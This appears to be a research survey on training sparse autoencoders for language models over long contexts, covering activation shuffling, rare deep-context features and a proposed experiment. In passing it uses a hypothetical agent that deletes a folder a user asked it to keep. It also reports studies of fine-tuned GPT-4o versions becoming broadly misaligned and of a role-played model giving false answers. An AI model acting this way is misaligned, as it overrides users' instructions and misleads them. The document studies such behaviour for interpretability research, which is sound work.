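No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure SAE error, L0 or delta loss by position at 32,000 tokens or more. The closest is *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, which compares dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. One is an ordinary dictionary trained on single tokens from chats, and another is trained on the average activation over a turn of conversation. The documents are about 150 times longer than the average turn in the training data.

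For each document, the paper compares descriptions of the most active latents. On a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the ordinary dictionary's most active latents covered stocks and investment but not macroeconomics. On a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, they covered deep learning and academic writing but not computer graphics. The turn-averaged dictionary's most active latents covered all of these topics.

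Length may not be the reason for these gaps. On held-out chat turns of normal length, an automated judge already preferred the turn-averaged dictionary's descriptions to the ordinary dictionary's in most comparisons. The ranking could also have left out relevant latents, because the paper sums each latent's values over the whole document and keeps only the top 128. A computer graphics latent could have fired correctly in a few places without making the list.

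*S³-Attention* (2026) trains TopK dictionaries on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and uses them to retrieve relevant passages from inputs that can exceed 18,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,000 for some summarisation tasks. Its benchmarks measure the quality of the final answers. High scores would show that enough latents still work for retrieval, but retrieval can succeed even when reconstructions are poor.

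Fine-tuning on longer texts is an obvious remedy, but no published dictionary seems to have been fine-tuned this way. He et al. expect that a small amount would be enough for Llama Scope and leave it to future work. The researchers who studied GPT-2's layer 0 also suggest it for their dictionary. The closest method is in *Gemma Scope 2*, where McDougall et al. take dictionaries trained on pretraining text and fine-tune them on responses that the chat models generated, which converges faster than training from scratch. This adapts the dictionaries to a new kind of text, but not specifically to longer texts.

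Fine-tuning would probably correct misfiring position latents first. They affect nearly every token past the training length, so even a small sample of long documents contains thousands of examples. A feature that appears in only a few long documents would need far more data, even if the average error had already returned to normal.

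## Shuffling activation buffers

If a pipeline passed activations to the SAE in the order the language model produces them, a batch of 4,096 would come from only four contexts of 1,024 tokens. Mixing activations from many texts in a buffer largely prevents this at ordinary context lengths. But at 32,768 tokens, a typical buffer of a million activations holds only about 31 contexts, so the activations are much less well mixed.

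### What correlated tokens do to a batch

Tokens from one text share a subject and a style as well as much of their context, so the SAE tends to make similar errors on them. In a batch of B tokens, the variance of the average gradient is roughly

(v / B)(1 + cρ)

Here v is the variance of a single token's gradient, c is the average number of other tokens in the batch from the same context, and ρ is the correlation between the gradients of two such tokens. The batch's average gradient has the same variance as an average over B / (1 + cρ) independent tokens. With ρ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the unshuffled batch has c = 1,023 and is equivalent to about 40 independent tokens, although the SAE still has to process all 4,096.

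Tokens from the same text are more correlated for some latents than for others. A latent for commas gets similar examples from any text, while one for tax law may fire on hundreds of tokens in one text and on none in the next fifty texts. Poor shuffling therefore adds the most noise to latents that depend on the subject or the wider context. A lower learning rate can compensate by averaging the updates over more batches, so the main drawback of poor shuffling should be slower training.

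Poor mixing also causes problems for sparsity rules that fix the average number of active latents per token across a batch. Suppose BatchTopK allows an average of 32, but tokens in half of all texts (the easy ones) need 20 and tokens in the other half (the hard ones) need 44. In a well-mixed batch, the hard tokens can use the capacity that the easy tokens don't need. In a batch from a single text, tokens get an average of 32 whether they need 20 or 44. The average need varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.4 latents per token if each batch draws evenly on 977 random texts, and 2.2 if it draws on 31.

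BatchTopK also needs a fixed threshold once training ends, because a user may run the dictionary on one text at a time. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tested a version that shares one limit across all tokens and layers, in a dictionary that predicts the outputs of Qwen3-8B's feed-forward blocks. Replacing the batch-wide rule with thresholds raised the unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0% and lowered the average number of active latents from 360 to 289. They attribute this to latents that fire in bursts, because the method estimates each latent's threshold only from batches in which that latent fired, which makes the threshold too high, especially for rare latents. All their runs mixed tokens in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether better mixing would help.

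Correlated batches may also produce more dead latents. A 2023 recipe for training dictionaries on a one-layer language model lists too many tokens per context as a likely cause, along with small batches and high learning rates, but gives no figures.

### Fill, shuffle, serve half, refill

SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, includes a function called mixing_buffer that works as follows:

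1. Run the language model on new texts and add their activations until the buffer is full.
2. Shuffle the whole buffer.
3. Divide half of it into batches and train on them.
4. Keep the other half and fill the empty space with activations from new texts.
5. Return to step 2.

In *All of Jakub Smékal's Comments + Replies*, Smékal asks why a similar recipe refills its buffer of about 500,000 tokens at the halfway point. He was told that this quickly brings many different prompts into the buffer, so tokens from the same prompt are less likely to share a batch.

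A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the buffer holds N activations, with T from each context. Just after the first fill, a token shares its batch with about BT/N others from its context. If the pipeline uses a fraction s of the buffer before each refill, the long-run average is

c ≈ (BT / N) · 1 / (2 − s)

Emptying the buffer before each refill (s = 1) does not reduce c. Refilling once half the buffer has been used reduces c by a third, because the leftovers from older contexts become sparser with each cycle. Refilling after every batch can at most halve c, so using a larger buffer or taking fewer tokens from each context matters more.

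Zhuo and colleagues do refill after every batch. They keep 512 random positions from each sequence (or all of them if the sequence is shorter) in a buffer of 163,840 positions and draw batches of 8,192. By the formula, each token shares its batch with about 26 others from its sequence at first and about 13 later. The buffer has few entries because each one contains 72 vectors, the input and output of the feed-forward block at each of 36 layers. The whole buffer takes up as much space as 11.8 million ordinary activations.

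One example in SAELens's documentation shuffles 100,000 activations from documents of 1,024 tokens. Another, for a classifier of film reviews, holds 16 groups of eight reviews, each padded or cut to 256 tokens. SAELens's *Training SAEs* tutorial uses 64 groups of 16 contexts of 256 tokens each. The table shows how well these buffers mix just after the first fill, assuming a batch of 4,096 for the tutorial and the two invented cases at the bottom.

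| Buffer | Activations | Kept per context | Contexts | Batch | Tokens per context in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens, mixing example | 100,000 | 1,024 | 98 | 4,096 | 42 |
| SAELens, film reviews | 32,768 | 256 | 128 | 4,096 | 32 |
| SAELens, tutorial | 262,144 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 163,840 | 512 | 320 | 8,192 | 26 |
| One million, short contexts | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 977 | 4,096 | 4 |
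| One million, long contexts | 1,000,000 | 32,768 | 31 | 4,096 | 134 |

The examples are meant to show how the code works, so their sizes aren't recommendations. But copying the 100,000-activation buffer gives ten times as many tokens per context in each batch as a buffer of a million would.

Longer contexts mean fewer texts in the mixing example's buffer, because that example fixes the number of activations. The tutorial fixes the number of contexts instead, so raising its context length from 256 to 32,768 would leave the mixing the same but increase the buffer to 33.6 million activations, which would probably not fit in memory.

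### Keeping long contexts mixed

With ρ still at 0.1, a batch of 4,096 from the million-activation buffer is equivalent to about 2,900 independent tokens at a context length of 1,024, and about 280 at 32,768. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, since tokens thousands of positions apart should have less in common than nearby ones. But the formula also ignores the fact that successive batches draw on the same contexts. If the pipeline refills half the buffer at a time, it adds only about 15 new 32,768-token contexts every 122 batches. A latent for tax law might be updated in all 122 and then not again for thousands of steps.

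To get back to four tokens per context, the buffer has to grow in proportion to the context length, to about 32 million activations. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 KiB at 16-bit precision, so the buffer would grow from 8 GB to 262 GB.

The alternative is to keep the buffer at a million activations and store only 1,024 random positions from each long context. The language model still has to process the other 31,744 tokens. By the estimate in the section on context length, each stored activation from a model like Gemma 2 2B takes about 55 times as much computation as with short contexts. A compromise is to keep 4,096 positions per context in a buffer of 4 million. The larger buffer needs about 33 GB for Llama-3.1-8B, and this approach discards seven of every eight activations instead of 31 of every 32.

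Subsampling also draws the same number of activations from more texts. A larger buffer can't do this, because shuffling only changes the order of the activations. Four billion activations come from about 3.9 million contexts of 1,024 tokens, but from only 122,000 full contexts of 32,768. Keeping 1,024 positions from each long context brings the number of texts back to 3.9 million.

This also affects which latents count as dead. Suppose a latent fires many times in one text in 1,000 and never in the others. Ten million tokens cover about 9,800 short contexts, so the latent will almost certainly fire in at least one. They cover only 305 full long contexts, and the latent has a 74% chance of firing in none of them. A training scheme that resets latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens could then erase one that works correctly.

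The pipeline should keep a fixed fraction of the positions in each document, because keeping a fixed number changes the mix of texts. In the invented corpus from the section on context length, documents of 500 tokens contain 32% of all tokens. If the pipeline kept up to 512 positions from every document, these documents would supply 90% of the sample.

Shuffling the texts before running the language model also helps, and it adds almost no overhead. If a pipeline cuts a novel into 50 windows and processes them in order, all 50 may end up in the buffer together, and the number of windows would then overstate how well the buffer is mixed. Sorting texts by length to reduce padding can have a similar effect. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by length before running the model, then shuffles their activations in a buffer of a million tokens.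 Such a buffer needs to draw on several length groups, or it will sometimes contain only short texts and sometimes only long ones.

### Storing everything on disk

A pipeline that stores all its activations can in principle shuffle them perfectly. The 2023 recipe came close by running 40 million contexts through the one-layer model, keeping 250 positions from each, and shuffling the resulting 10 billion activations together. A batch of 8,192 activations then contains, on average, less than one pair from the same context. Storing and shuffling this many activations was practical because each had only 512 coordinates.

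Storing activations from larger models takes a lot of disk space. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations for Gemma Scope at 32-bit precision. Storing 8 billion activations per site for every site and layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project used about 20. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took about 33 terabytes after compression.

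Reading the data back can also be a bottleneck. To train one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed, Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second. They therefore set up servers that load batches from disk and share them among several training runs. Each server handles one continuous stretch of the data and continually replaces its oldest batches.

Storing activations is usually much cheaper than rerunning the language model. But generating them during training makes more sense when disk space or reading speed is limited, or when a team already knows exactly which SAEs it wants and can train them all in one pass, as the text-detector project did for every layer of a model.

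Gemma Scope stores all its activations on disk but shuffles them only within buckets of about a million, or 244 batches. For Gemma 2 9B, one bucket takes roughly 13 GiB, which fits in memory, whereas a global shuffle would have to move vectors among 100 TiB of files.

### Does better shuffling matter?

McDougall and colleagues kept the same shuffling method for Gemma Scope 2. The method relies on an untested guess that a perfect shuffle would help little, which is plausible for short contexts. If the training sequences had 1,024 tokens, like those used for evaluation, a bucket would mix 977 sequences, and at ρ = 0.1 a perfect shuffle would raise the effective size of each batch from about 2,900 independent tokens to nearly 4,096. The same bucket size is harder to justify for much longer sequences.

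No published experiment seems to compare different degrees of mixing while holding everything else fixed. In an online discussion, one researcher expected, based on intuition and preliminary experiments, that training without shuffling would eventually reach the same result, but much less efficiently. Another participant doubted that the loss of efficiency would be large with batches of 131,072 tokens, since even an unshuffled batch would contain 2,048 separate contexts of 64 tokens. They also thought the loss of efficiency might grow with model size, if information shared across the context makes up more of each activation in larger models.

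The closest controlled study, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026), varies how many different activations the SAE is trained on, not how well they are mixed. It fixes the total length of training and either uses new activations throughout or repeats a smaller stored set up to 128 times. Most runs used BatchTopK dictionaries for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token.

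Very small sets clearly hurt. With 16,000 latents and 128 million training examples, repeating a million activations gave an FVE of 0.580, compared with 0.639 for all-new data. But the benefit of new data soon levelled off. In the longest runs, with 1.28 billion examples, these were the smallest sets that came within 0.005 of the best FVE:

| Latents | Different activations | Passes over the set |
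|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 |

Each case is about 1,250 different activations per latent. For the smallest dictionary, this cuts storage from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB. The same levelling off appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen models, and with mathematical text and Python code, though each setting had only one training run.

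These results contradict the 2023 recipe, which advised against repeating any data. The results may differ because the groups measured different things. The 2023 researchers looked closely at how many rare features their dictionaries found, while FVE mostly reflects common ones. In shorter runs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, automated interpretability scores came close to their best only with 160 million different activations, two to four times as many as FVE needed, although the gains were small.

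The rule of 1,250 activations per latent also depends on how many texts the activations come from. Koriagin and colleagues note that a feature present on a fraction p of tokens is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and that repeating those activations doesn't add it. Activations from the same text aren't independent, so for a feature tied to a subject, counting texts is more realistic. Twenty million activations come from about 19,500 contexts of 1,024 tokens, but from only 610 full contexts of 32,768. A subject that appears in one text in 1,000 has a 54% chance of being missing from the 610 contexts.

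## Whether features found only deep in long contexts are lost

Most dictionaries are trained on texts of one or two thousand tokens, while language models now process agent transcripts of 50,000 tokens or more. A dictionary trained on short texts could miss features that appear only deep in long ones. Nobody seems to have shown that any important feature is lost this way, but no published experiment rules it out.

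### Three ways to lose a feature

Suppose a user tells an agent early on to keep a certain folder. Some 20,000 tokens later, the agent is about to delete it, and one direction in the model's activations represents the conflict with the earlier instruction. A dictionary can fail to reveal this in three ways:

- The pipeline never samples the feature. If every training window has 1,024 tokens, the model never sees the instruction and the deletion together, so the feature doesn't arise.
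- The pipeline samples the feature too rarely for a latent to form, because few of the training texts are long enough.
- Some latents do respond to the feature, but researchers wrote their descriptions from short examples and labelled them, say, "commands that delete files".

These losses need different remedies. A feature that never occurs in the sample needs longer windows, while one that occurs too rarely needs more deep tokens or a larger dictionary. A badly described latent only needs a new description based on long examples.

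### How rare is too rare

Take a feature that fires on one in 100,000 tokens past position 16,384 and never before, and a dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens. The number of training examples depends on how much of the sample lies that deep:

| Training texts | Share past position 16,384 | Firings | One firing per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcripts of 50,000 tokens | 67% | 54,000 | 149,000 tokens |
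| The invented corpus, truncated at 32,768 | 13% | 10,700 | 750,000 tokens |
| A corpus with few long documents | 0.1% | 80 | 100 million tokens |
| Any corpus, in windows of 1,024 | 0% | 0 | never |

By the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, a dictionary needs roughly 750,000 live latents to have an even chance of including one for the feature in the second row, and 100 million for the feature in the third. Their largest dictionary had about an eighth of that second number. Under the formula p(a² − λ), the feature in the third row would have to be about 11 times as strong as the one in the second to reduce the training loss by as much.

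Even if a latent forms in the third row's case, it has a 90% chance of not activating for 10 million tokens and so counting as dead under the 10-million-token rule, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, also uses. Training then includes it in an extra loss term that uses dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary misses. This could pull the latent away from its feature. *Qwen-Scope* applies the same extra term.

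Even the 13% case is less safe if the feature fires in bursts. If it fires 20 times in each document where it occurs, the 10,700 firings come from only about 530 documents, and a stretch of 10 million tokens has about a 50% chance of containing none of those documents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect dictionaries to miss features below some frequency. Assuming that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, they prove that a dictionary of limited size, with suitable sparsity, approximately recovers the directions most prevalent in its training data, and that larger dictionaries also recover less prevalent ones. The proof also covers features that occur only when a broader one does, as a feature found only deep in long contexts would if it always accompanied a late-position signal.

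Their experiments broadly agree. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. The share of features that matched between dictionaries trained on different kinds of data was 26% to 59%. But these dictionaries are for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the results don't show how the ranking works for single tokens deep in a text.

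### Do activations change with depth?

Longer windows matter only if activations deep in a text contain something that short texts lack. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) provides some preliminary evidence. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active on English texts with those active on the same texts in French. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

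Overlap increased with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact of accidental firings or of features for position, which would be active in both languages whatever the text meant. Alternatively, the model might represent the meaning more fully as it processes more text, and share more of that representation between languages.

To find out which, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired paragraphs with each other, then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so sentence length should affect both comparisons equally. The last sentences generally overlapped more. As a baseline, they paired unrelated English and French sentences, and the last sentences overlapped less than the first. A position signal common to all late sentences should have raised the overlap in the baseline too, so late activations seem more specific to what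 the text is about.

The experiment used paragraphs, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues over the tens of thousands of tokens in an agent transcript. It found that the model uses the dictionary's features in more specific combinations later in a paragraph, but it couldn't detect features that the dictionary lacks.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, studied activations without a dictionary. For each position, they collected activations from many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This dimension rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with the same statistics at every position.

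This is awkward for sparse autoencoders because they apply the same sparsity rule at every position. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary in at least as many ways as the dictionary has active latents, some neighbouring activations must get different sets of latents, even when the reconstruction error is low. A single slowly changing property could then appear as a series of unrelated latents switching on and off, and would be hard to recognise from the latents' descriptions.

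However, a higher dimension doesn't necessarily mean new features, since more of the familiar ones may be active together. The analysis also covered contexts of about 500 tokens, which fit inside an ordinary training window.

### Directions that change their meaning

A latent can keep firing on long texts while its description stops being true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such a change using linear probes, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They added a yes/no question to a conversation, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the model's activation at the answer. A probe trained on basic factual questions learned a direction that separates true answers from false ones. For a set of questions, they then computed

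margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A positive margin means that true answers lie further along the "factual" direction.

One conversation was a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A conversation about the model's consciousness produced a similar reversal. The researchers had trained the probe partly on prompts in which the model was told to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was about to favour.

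Length alone doesn't seem to cause the reversal. A science-fiction story that the researchers requested at ten pages barely changed the margins, while a few turns of role play could reverse them. The reversal depends on what has been established in the conversation, and there is more room to establish unusual things in a long transcript.

If latents behave like this probe, a latent described as "true statements" could fire on false statements late in a conversation. Training on longer texts might not produce a new latent, because the model would still be using the old direction. However, Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and concepts, and did not test a dictionary. They also can't rule out that asking the question changes the model's state.

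### Finding the right latent on new data

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma Scope latents that show whether a question is answerable. They selected latents on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and tested them on four other datasets. The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with 90% for a probe on the raw activations. Both methods' results varied widely on the other datasets.

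At layer 20, the dictionary contained good latents for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining several of the latents it had selected didn't help on new data either. So if a known latent fails on long transcripts, the dictionary may still contain the feature, and a researcher would need to repeat the search on those transcripts to find out.

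Some information may still be missing after a thorough search. In image experiments, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the original activations identified the classes with an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with an ordinary SAE. This comparison overstates the loss because the classifier had more supervision. The paper also finds that latents can detect an unfamiliar concept accurately but cover only part of it.

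Longer training texts may not fix poor transfer if the training objective causes it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that ordinary training encourages latents to rely on shortcuts, and reports better results on unfamiliar data when training includes masking. If that is right, a long-context dictionary trained without masking could learn new shortcuts from long texts.

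Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) reported the closest test on agents in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites and gave it a list of possible actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent chose something not on the list, such as a search box that didn't exist. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's activations contained information about the error before it wrote anything.

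A pretrained dictionary was much less informative. The ten latents that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the error. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the field needs dictionaries trained on agent transcripts, since features for tracking a goal or committing to a plan may be absent from ordinary text.

The experiment doesn't establish that the dictionary lacked such features, because the probe and the dictionary were applied to different activations. The probe did best on the last prompt token at layer 18, while the dictionary was applied to the action list at layer 27, the model's final layer. Ten latents are also a small sample, and the tokens a latent promotes may be weak evidence of when it fires. Applying a layer 18 dictionary to the last prompt token would be a fairer test.

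Another of their results suggests that agents use information from earlier steps. When the researchers corrupted the action list with noise, the agent could often still choose a valid element it had used before, because it could recover that element from its action history. A window that leaves out this history changes how the model makes the decision.

### The case for reuse

There is a good argument that little is lost. A model can behave unusually without unusual activations, by combining familiar features in a new situation. The conflict between an instruction and a deletion also occurs in short texts, perhaps with only 200 tokens between them. Later layers have fixed weights, so it would be efficient for the model to represent the conflict in the same direction at either distance. A dictionary trained on short texts would then have a suitable latent if its sample included such conflicts.

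The OpenAI dictionary mentioned above supports this view. It learned 2.1 million latents from the base version of GPT-4o, run on ordinary documents in windows of 1,024 tokens. The researchers then applied it to chats with versions that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as bad code. They found latents for personas that control this behaviour, even though the dictionary had not trained on the misaligned models. But such successes don't show how many other features the dictionary missed, and they involve a new kind of behaviour more than long contexts.

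Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to transcripts of another model playing the strategy game Diplomacy, each about 50,000 tokens long. They looked for latents whose activity changed during the player's training, then grouped related latents into hypotheses. Of these 29 hypotheses, 26 helped language-model judges tell early samples of play from late ones, compared with 9 of 20 single latents and 3 of 14 hypotheses based on written summaries of the transcripts.

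But Yan and colleagues cut the transcripts into windows of 1,024 tokens, and the successful hypotheses describe behaviour visible in a short passage, such as correcting oneself in mid-thought, switching languages or posing as Napoleon. The judges also saw samples of only 250 tokens, which disadvantages hypotheses about long-term strategy. Human experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highly, probably because they captured such strategies. The study shows that a short-context dictionary can be useful on agent transcripts, but it provides no evidence about features that need more than 1,024 tokens of context.

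The reuse argument also depends on how the language model was trained. If long texts were rare in its training data, it has probably learned few features that occur only deep in them. But some models are now trained on long transcripts. Yan and colleagues' two training runs produced 6,400 games, or about 320 million tokens, and two-thirds of those tokens lie past position 16,384. A model trained this way has many chances to learn features that occur only deep in a context, and a dictionary trained on short windows of ordinary documents would miss them.

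### Dictionaries for reasoning traces and long documents

Several recent dictionaries do train on model-written reasoning, which can run to many thousands of tokens, but they use short windows or averages:

- *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains a dictionary with 65,536 latents on 108 million tokens of reasoning, in sequences of 1,024 tokens.
- *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses windows of 2,048 tokens on OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1.
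- *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averages activations over each of 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces, and allows only three active latents per sentence.

Suppose a model makes a calculation at token 300 and checks it at token 8,000. A pipeline that keeps only the first 2,048 tokens drops the check, and one that cuts the trace into consecutive 2,048-token windows puts the calculation and the check in separate windows. Neither sample can contain a feature that depends on comparing the two.

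*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses a dictionary with 82,944 latents to look for recurring writing habits in generated books. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests dictionaries trained on chats on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. No published dictionary seems to have been trained token by token on whole agent transcripts with all the preceding text in context.

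### Why average error can't settle it

The 12% rise in error that He and colleagues found late in long documents is compatible with either view. Suppose the conflict feature accounts for 10% of an activation's squared norm when present, and occurs on one deep token in 100,000. If the dictionary misses it completely, the average error rises by a millionth of the typical squared norm. If the dictionary otherwise leaves 20% of the squared norm unexplained, that is a 0.0005% increase in error, which is too small to notice.

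At the same baseline, a 12% increase equals 2.4% of the squared norm. This could result from missing 24,000 such features, or from missing a single position signal that accounts for 2.4% of the squared norm of every deep activation and is unrelated to what the agent is doing.

A rise in L0 is just as ambiguous, because extra latents in a long transcript could reflect either richer content or interference. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that in a small GPT-2 model trained on clean children's stories, a typo in every word increased the number of different latents active over a text by nearly 30%. The paper considers these extra latents spurious. If existing latents represent a deep feature but have misleading descriptions, error and L0 may not change at all.

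### An experiment that could decide

The experiment needs a language model that accepts long inputs and a collection of long texts, including agent transcripts, reasoning traces and books. It would work as follows:

1. Choose the training tokens once, from all depths of the texts. For the short-context dictionaries, run the model with at most 1,023 tokens before each chosen token. For the long-context dictionaries, give it everything that comes before.
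2. Train five dictionaries of each type from different random seeds, with the same number of tokens and latents, the same sparsity and equally well-mixed batches.
3. Run all ten on the same held-out texts at full length, recording where each latent fires.
4. Match latents between dictionaries, and look for those that only the long-context type learns.
5. Test whether the latents reveal long-range properties for which the researchers know the right answer.

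Both types use the same tokens, as in the length test proposed earlier, so that only the context differs. Using whole transcripts makes the experiment feasible. With transcripts of 50,000 tokens, a budget of 500 million training tokens would include about 3,400 firings of the feature from the rarity calculation.

Several seeds are necessary because dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two dictionaries for Pythia-160M trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of their latents matched. With one dictionary of each type, a researcher could easily mistake this variation for an effect of context.

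Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and matched two latents if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

In the proposed experiment, a latent from one long-context dictionary would be a candidate if the other four long-context dictionaries all had a match and none of the five short-context ones did. If context made no difference, and a latent had the same chance r of reappearing in any run, the probability of this pattern would be

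r⁴(1 − r)⁵

which is never more than about 0.2%. In a dictionary with 65,536 latents, chance would therefore produce at most about 135 candidates on average. Several thousand candidates that fire mainly at deep positions would be strong evidence that short contexts change what a dictionary learns.

The short-context dictionary may still cover a candidate that has no match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that rarely reappear across runs still lie in a similar subspace in each run, so another dictionary may describe the same content with different directions. Researchers should therefore test whether a few short-context latents together can predict when the candidate fires. If they can, the short-context dictionary covers the feature.

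The long-range properties should be impossible to guess from nearby text. For example, two transcripts could end with the same 5,000 tokens, in which a folder is deleted, while only one contains an instruction 20,000 tokens earlier to keep it. This avoids a problem raised in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), which questions whether latents associated with reasoning reflect the reasoning itself or just words common in such text. Another version could place the instruction only 300 tokens before the deletion. If the same latent fires at both distances, the model is reusing a short-range feature.

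Researchers would train probes for each property on the raw activations and on the latents of each type of dictionary. The combination of results indicates what happened:

| Raw activations | Long-context latents | Short-context latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fails | Probe fails | Probe fails | The model has no linear representation of the property at this layer |
| Probe works | Probe works | Probe fails | Training on short contexts lost the feature |
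| Probe works | Probe fails | Probe fails | The feature is too rare, or the dictionary is too small or its training objective unsuitable |
| Probe works | Probe works | Probe works | Short contexts are enough, though descriptions may need revising |

The probes need testing on tasks and formats they weren't trained on. In the web-agent study, changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list made the probe much less accurate, so it had partly learned the format. A probe that works only on the format it was trained on could make a dictionary look better or worse than it is.

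Training one more set of long-context dictionaries would show whether features are lost because tokens deep in the context are rare. This set would use the same total number of tokens, but only 0.1% of them would come from past position 16,384, as in a corpus with few long documents. If these dictionaries miss features that the other long-context dictionaries learn, the pipeline has to collect more deep tokens as well as accept longer inputs.

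## Sampling for long-range features: deep positions, turn averages and temporal losses

Some long-range features stay active over many tokens, such as the subject of a document or a persona the model has adopted. Others are active only briefly, such as the conflict between an early instruction to keep a folder and a command to delete it 20,000 tokens later. Collecting more activations from deep positions can help the dictionary learn both kinds. Averaging activations, or adding a loss that favours steady latents, helps mainly with lasting features and can make brief ones harder to find.

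### Oversampling deep positions

The simplest remedy is to raise the share of deep tokens in the training data and leave the SAE unchanged. In the earlier example, a feature fires on one in 100,000 tokens past position 16,384. When only 0.1% of the corpus was that deep, the feature fired just 80 times in 8 billion training tokens. If the share were 20%, it would fire 16,000 times, or once per 500,000 tokens. By the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, a dictionary would then need about 500,000 live latents, instead of 100 million, to have an even chance of containing a latent for the feature.

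The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the long documents by counting tokens, before running the language model.
2. Run them at full length and keep deep positions until they make up 20% of the sample. With 50,000-token transcripts, 1.6 billion deep tokens take about 48,000 transcripts.
3. Fill the other 80% from the ordinary sample, and include early positions from the same long documents.

Those early positions matter because SAEs tend to merge features that occur together. If all the deep tokens came from agent transcripts and all the others from web pages, the dictionary could not separate depth from subject matter.

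Oversampling reduces the frequency of features that occur only at shallow positions by a fifth. The saving p(a² − λ) from giving each one a latent falls by the same fraction, so some of the rarest may lose their latents. There are also only 48,000 transcripts, so a feature that occurs in one transcript in 10,000 would appear in about five of them. Keeping a tenth of the deep positions would spread the sample over 480,000 transcripts, but the language model would have to process 24 billion tokens instead of 2.4 billion.

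Reweighting can correct for the changed mix. If q is a token's natural share of the data and q′ its share after oversampling, the pipeline multiplies that token's loss by

w = (q / q′)^β

With β = 1, the average loss is the same as before oversampling. This defeats much of the purpose, because a latent for the deep feature reduces the loss no more than before. The remaining benefit is less noisy training, since the SAE learns from 16,000 examples with small weights instead of 80 with full weight. With β = 0, the deep tokens keep their full 20%. With β = ½, they get about 14 times their natural weight.

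The weight has to multiply the sparsity penalty as well as the squared error. Otherwise a deep feature would need w·a² to exceed λ, and with w = 1/200 almost none would meet that threshold. For a dictionary that will mostly run on long transcripts, β = 0 is the natural choice. No published dictionary seems to have been trained with oversampling by position, so these figures are calculations, not experimental results.

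### A short fine-tune on long sequences

A team that already has a dictionary can continue training it on long texts, though this is untested. 500 million tokens is a reasonable starting point. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B from scratch on that many tokens, in sequences of 4,096, and its main experiments use the dictionaries that explain over 85% of the variance. Sequences of 32,768 tokens would add about 44% to the language model's computation, by the estimate in the section on context length.

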